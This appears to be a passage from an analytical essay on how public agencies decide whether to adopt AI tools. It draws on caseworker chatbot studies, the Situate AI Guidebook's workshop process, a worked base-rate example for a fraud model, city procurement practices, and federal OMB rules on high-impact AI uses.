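Much of the evidence comes from risk models designed in the 2010s, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge this progress but expect it to make people underestimate workers even more. But developers are right to be confident if AI can now do the tasks they say it can.

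Recent evidence suggests that AI helps caseworkers answer questions that have clear answers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food benefits. The 31 caseworkers who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were correct. Caseworkers scored 76% when at least 96% of the suggestions were correct, and even the least accurate set of suggestions raised scores by 8 percentage points. One of the researchers works at Nava Labs, and Nava built the chatbot that inspired the study.

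Workers don't always know more than the software. On hard questions, caseworkers scored only 65% even when all the chatbot's suggestions were right, because they often rejected them. They could also be too trusting, and on easy questions a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). An agency therefore has to test a chatbot's answers itself rather than rely on the impressions of the staff who use it.

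Staff may be better judges of whether a tool is useful, and they can stop using even an accurate one. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, apparently of the same chatbot, in which use tended to decline.

Some well-known failures are probably out of date. The Roosevelt Institute describes how New York City's chatbot told journalists that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. A current model would be much less likely to make that mistake.

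Some problems will remain however good the models become, but newer models may reduce others. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Erina Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, to read about 6,000 notes from 100 Canadian child welfare cases and pick out those relevant to each family's agreed plan. It matched human readers 80% of the time in short cases and 73% in the longest ones. Unfamiliar acronyms caused some of the errors, and a newer model might well understand them. Capability also seems to be less of an obstacle for agencies that must keep records on their own computers. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites a test in which small local models were competitive with larger commercial ones at a similar task.

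But the data limited the model, which often couldn't tell which parent a note was about because the researchers had removed names to protect families. And sometimes the staff disagreed about the right answer. One plan called for a mediator between separated parents, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up doing the job. Managers might say this didn't count towards the plan, because mediation isn't part of a caseworker's duties, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. A better model can't settle this until the agency decides what counts, and caseworkers can obviously contribute to that decision. Similarly, a more accurate version of Allegheny's tool would still predict removal instead of harm.

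Better AI also doesn't settle who is responsible for its mistakes. British councils are rapidly introducing software that turns social workers' conversations into written notes. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, Parker (2026) says these tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. Many social workers are enthusiastic, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. This suggests that workers who are asked early won't always say no. The software may also solve part of the data-entry problem that worried the American workers.

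The institute also found that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes, as Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports. A better model would make fewer errors, but someone would still have to decide whether the council, the vendor or the social worker is responsible for the rest. If the social worker will be responsible, she has a strong claim to be consulted before the council buys the software.

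## How an agency could decide: the Situate AI Guidebook and its limits

Kawakami and her co-authors published the first version of the Situate AI Guidebook in 2024 to give agencies a way to discuss whether to use a proposed AI tool. It lists questions about the tool and suggests a process for discussing them.

### Writing the questions

From November 2022 to June 2023, Kawakami and colleagues worked with 32 people from four public agencies and three community advocacy groups. Seven were agency leaders, seven built or analysed AI tools, seven were frontline workers and 11 were community advocates. The researchers couldn't reach enough frontline workers through the agencies, so they added social work graduate students with field experience.

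Each participant chose a scenario, such as proposing a new algorithm or adopting one that others already used, and suggested questions an agency should discuss. The researchers showed them earlier participants' suggestions only afterward. The final list has 132 questions, including a few repeats. A question about whether the tool serves the agency's priorities or the community's appears three times.

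| Topic | Questions | Who should attend, at a minimum | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Leaders, AI developers, frontline workers, community members | Who benefits from the tool? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | AI developers, frontline workers, community members, legal experts | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | AI developers | Have the definitions in the data changed over time? |
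| Organisational governance | 24 | Leaders, AI developers, frontline workers | Who will monitor the tool after launch? |

The first topic includes the choice of what to predict, so frontline workers should take part in the decision that caused so much trouble in Allegheny. Leaving the data questions to developers is harder to defend. One such question is whether "reunification" has always meant returning a child to a parent, and an experienced caseworker would probably know the answer sooner than a developer.

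### From proposal to published report

The agency appoints a facilitator, who picks one or more topics and invites suitable people to a workshop. The guidebook has 132 questions, too many for one meeting, so it recommends a shorter set for each topic, including 19 of the 52 questions on goals. Participants can swap in others. The facilitator notes their answers and disagreements, and the group returns later to anything it couldn't answer.

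The facilitator then writes a report that gives a recommendation, the reasons for it, any remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each. In the last stage, the agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum for anonymous comments. It then tells the public how it will deal with their concerns.

One frontline worker wanted attendance at the workshop to be compulsory, because busy colleagues might skip it and the volunteers might not be typical. The same worker thought social workers would find it easier to raise concerns if they first met separately and wrote their concerns down. That would take little effort, and it might help agencies hear from staff, who had kept quiet when asked to try out nearly finished tools.

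### Working through the fraud model

The proposed model for finding unsuspected fraud is a good test of the questions. In what is probably another account of the same project, a participant told Kawakami and colleagues that the team tried to get the leaders who had asked for the model "away from this". The team expected many false alarms, and a fraud investigation is highly intrusive for an innocent person.

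The paper gives no figures for the project, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the agency has 100,000 cases and 1% are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest cases.

- Of the 1,000 fraudulent cases, the model flags 800 and misses 200.
- Of the 99,000 honest cases, it flags 4,950.
- The agency receives 5,750 referrals, of which 800, or about 14%, are fraud.

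The model clears 95% of honest cases, but honest cases outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% it wrongly flags make up about six in seven referrals. Catching more fraud would barely help, since a model that caught all of it would still be right in only 17% of its referrals. For half the referrals to be right, the model could flag no more than about 0.8% of honest cases.

One of the guidebook's questions leads directly to this calculation: "How rare is the event we are trying to predict?" Another is whether the tool would help the agency allocate scarce resources, which should prompt someone to ask how many referrals the investigators can handle. A team could do the sums before anyone built a model. But the rarity question isn't among the samples that the paper highlights for its topic, so a hurried facilitator might miss it. Asking what would happen if the tool worked perfectly wouldn't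 reveal the problem, because a perfect model would produce only 1,000 referrals, none of them for honest people.

The 1% figure would be hard to find in practice because an agency's records mostly show fraud that somebody suspected and investigated, and this model is meant to find the rest. The agency could first check a random sample of cases. If 1% are fraudulent, 1,000 checks should find about ten. That is a rough estimate, but if the checks found nothing, the agency would have little reason to build the model.

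The agency can't decide whether to go ahead from this arithmetic alone. A manager might reasonably want the tool, because its referrals would turn up fraud about 14 times as often as random checks, which would find it 1% of the time. Investigators could probably do better still by starting with the highest scores.

The harm to the 4,950 honest claimants depends on how the agency handles their claims. They may never notice if a clerk compares their claims with payroll records, but some of them may miss the rent if the agency stops their payments before checking. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) describes a fraud detection system that California's employment department bought during the pandemic. It led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate.

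The agency also has to decide how many honest people it is willing to investigate for each fraud it finds, and whether it matters if most of those people come from one group. Claimants and frontline workers can explain how an investigation harms a family. Someone must still weigh that harm against the public money recovered, and people may disagree about the result even if they accept the same figures.

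### What the guidebook leaves to the agency

Kawakami and colleagues originally planned to require everyone at a workshop to agree on the recommendation. Participants told them this was impractical and unnecessary, because agency staff have different values and goals. Dropping the requirement was probably right, since it would have let any one person block a recommendation for or against using AI. But the agency doesn't have to follow the recommendation, and the paper doesn't specify who must respond to it. The agency also chooses the facilitator, who decides which counter-arguments are important enough to include.

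The role of affected communities is unclear. Advocates were the largest group of participants, and the guidebook lists community members among the people needed for two of the four topics. Yet Kawakami and colleagues say this version isn't designed to support discussions between agency staff and people outside the agency. The public may first hear of a proposal when the agency publishes its recommendation. One advocate warned that community engagement tends to happen so late that "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". Comments on a published recommendation would come before the tool is built, but still late for anyone who objects to the goal.

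Publishing a report may not give outsiders much influence. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society about documents that technology companies publish, such as model cards. The interviewees thought the documents were valuable but had four concerns:

- Companies treat the people who use or are affected by AI as a secondary priority.
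- They document models that make them look good instead of the riskiest ones.
- They rely too much on transparency to bring about change.
- They shift responsibility for safe use onto users.

The study was about companies, but two of these concerns apply easily to the guidebook. An agency could hold workshops on harmless projects and publish the reports, while a riskier tool went ahead without a workshop. A parent who read a report about a risk score would know more about the score but have no new power to stop its use. The guidebook does better on the first concern, because many of its questions are about the people affected.

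It is also unclear whether the guidebook changes what agencies do. The agencies in the study planned to try it, and Kawakami and her colleagues call for research on how well it works in practice. In December 2025 the guidebook's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), still described version 1 as a work in progress and mentioned no pilots or evaluations. The paper is good evidence that people in these jobs think the questions are important, but it can't show that an agency would drop a bad project after discussing them.

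### Tools that arrive without a decision

The guidebook assumes that someone makes a proposal that others can discuss, but many tools reach agencies in other ways. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Five of the cities couldn't build their own AI.

In a formal purchase, the city publishes its requirements, staff score the bids and lawyers negotiate a contract, which leaves plenty of time for discussion. But cities often skip these steps for cheap products because they judge risk by price. In some cities, employees can buy inexpensive AI tools with a government card, or start using free ones, without telling anyone. One employee used a free transcription tool that didn't properly ask for consent to collect data, and a manager worried that it could give residents' information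 to the vendor. Cities can also reuse a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding their own terms.

The price of an AI tool doesn't show how risky it is to use. A free transcription tool might be fine for a meeting about parking but not for an interview with a child. The discussion therefore has to happen before each new use, whatever the tool cost. Three of the cities came close to this by having IT staff review AI tools separately from the formal purchasing process, which let them cover free products too. Another city sent even donated technology through its central procurement review.

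Vendors also hold much of the information an agency needs. Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors leaving out basic facts about their products unless the city asked. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give wrong answers. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and some employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One contract limited the city to five support calls. However, some cities rejected worrying products or negotiated changes. The sample leaned towards large cities, and smaller ones probably have less bargaining power.

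Software updates are harder still. Suppose a supplier updates an agency's case management software to add a button that summarises a family's file. Nobody at the agency has proposed or bought anything, and some caseworkers may be relying on the summaries before managers notice. The agency could require suppliers to give notice of new AI features and leave them switched off until staff have reviewed them. It would need to put this requirement in the contract, probably years before anyone knew what the features would be.

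### Sharing expertise between agencies

The federal centre that Kawakami and colleagues proposed in their 2025 policy memo partly responds to this imbalance between agencies and vendors. They suggest expanding an AI centre at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and other services for the federal government, so that it also helps state and local agencies. A small team of experts from government, universities and nonprofits would advise groups of agencies on real tasks, such as choosing between bids, drafting contracts and planning maintenance. Agencies would also share examples of their contracts online.

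A small county could then learn what to ask a vendor and what terms other places had obtained. It would still be a small customer, though. Agencies might have more leverage if they bought together, but the memo doesn't propose that.

The memo also gives less attention to frontline workers and affected communities, who are central to the fourth premise. Its list of people who would receive training includes agency leaders, data officers and procurement experts, but not these two groups. If the centre helped only the people who already make these decisions, they might negotiate a better contract but still buy a tool that caseworkers could have advised them against.

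### A guide that starts with the problem

Srinivasan and Laird wrote *To AI or Not to AI* for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology. Its premise, that agencies need help deciding whether to use AI at all, is nearly the same as the guidebook's. The two documents aren't entirely independent, since the Federation of American Scientists lists the center among the organisations that have consulted Kawakami.

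| | Kawakami and colleagues | Srinivasan and Laird |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A proposed AI tool | A problem the agency or the public faces |
| Who decides | A mixed group of staff makes a recommendation; the final decision-maker is unspecified | Senior officials, such as the chief AI officer, general counsel and programme directors, after consulting others |
| Non-AI options | Some questions ask whether technology is the right remedy | The agency must list alternatives and compare them with AI |
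| What the agency publishes | The recommendation, reasons and counter-arguments, followed by public comments | Its analysis of AI and the alternatives, at least when it goes ahead with AI |

A group that starts with the problem can consider solutions that it might miss if it started with the model. For fraud, Srinivasan and Laird suggest simple rules that flag odd claims, better software for human reviewers, public education and two-factor authentication, which makes it harder to claim in someone else's name. If stolen identities were the main problem, two-factor authentication might prevent more fraud than the hypothetical model could detect, without putting thousands of honest people under investigation.

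Srinivasan and Laird's guide also lists warning signs that should halt work on a tool, at least until the agency has done more research. These include a vendor that can't or won't answer the agency's questions, and any attempt to predict social outcomes, such as the risk of child abuse, which they say AI tends to be inherently bad at. That goes too far, because trials in Colorado and Northampton County found benefits from showing staff such predictions. A fixed rule is quicker than a discussion, but it can go out of date or be wrong from the start.

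The guidebook is better on participation and on recording dissent. Its process has frontline workers help write the recommendation, whereas in Srinivasan and Laird's guide officials consult people and then decide. Their guide also makes it optional to publish decisions against AI, although other agencies could learn from those decisions. An agency could sensibly use their guide to choose between solutions, then use the guidebook's questions if an AI tool is still an option.

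### What federal agencies have to do

Both guides are voluntary, but federal agencies also have binding rules. The main ones are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo by Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They don't apply to state or local governments, such as a county child welfare office or the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied.

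The memo encourages agencies to adopt AI faster but sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that detecting fraud in government services is high-impact. Before launching such a tool, an agency must test it and assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects, including its benefits compared with the existing process. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also give people a way to appeal, where appropriate, and stop using a tool that doesn't comply. It can exempt small pilots and waive requirements in some circumstances.

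An agency can't simply ignore these rules, as it can the guidebook. But the rules let an agency build or buy a tool before assessing it, as long as it completes the assessment before deployment. By then the agency may have already spent the money, which Kawakami and her co-authors want to avoid. Agencies must also offer the public and the tool's users a chance to give feedback, but only "where appropriate".

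A lot also depends on what counts as a "principal basis". In Allegheny, staff make the decision and the score is one input, so an agency with a similar tool might argue that the tool falls outside the definition, even though high scores influenced some screeners there. The Office of Personnel Management advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Vought's memo lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

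Compliance is incomplete so far. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 that agencies reported for 2025. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Agencies may have done the work without documenting it, and they had until April 2026 to document the new practices, but outsiders can't check the assessments without that information.

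The memo only partly covers software updates. It requires agencies to reassess a high-impact tool after a change that significantly alters its effects, but its definition of an "AI system" excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. The risk rules depend on how an agency uses AI, so they might still cover a benefits decision based on a word processor's summary, if someone noticed staff were using it that way.

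Newer federal rules mostly concern the terms of a purchase. A companion memo requires agencies to bring together legal, technical, privacy and operational staff when they plan to buy AI (Biometric Update, *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*). OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to add compliance with those principles to their policies for buying language models. More GSA purchasing rules were due to take effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

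Some states come closer to what Kawakami and her co-authors want. Srinivasan and Laird report that California's guidance on buying generative AI tells agencies to research the problem and possible solutions before they purchase anything. Virginia goes further, allowing its agencies to use AI only if they have compared several options, including their costs and benefits, and found AI to be the best.
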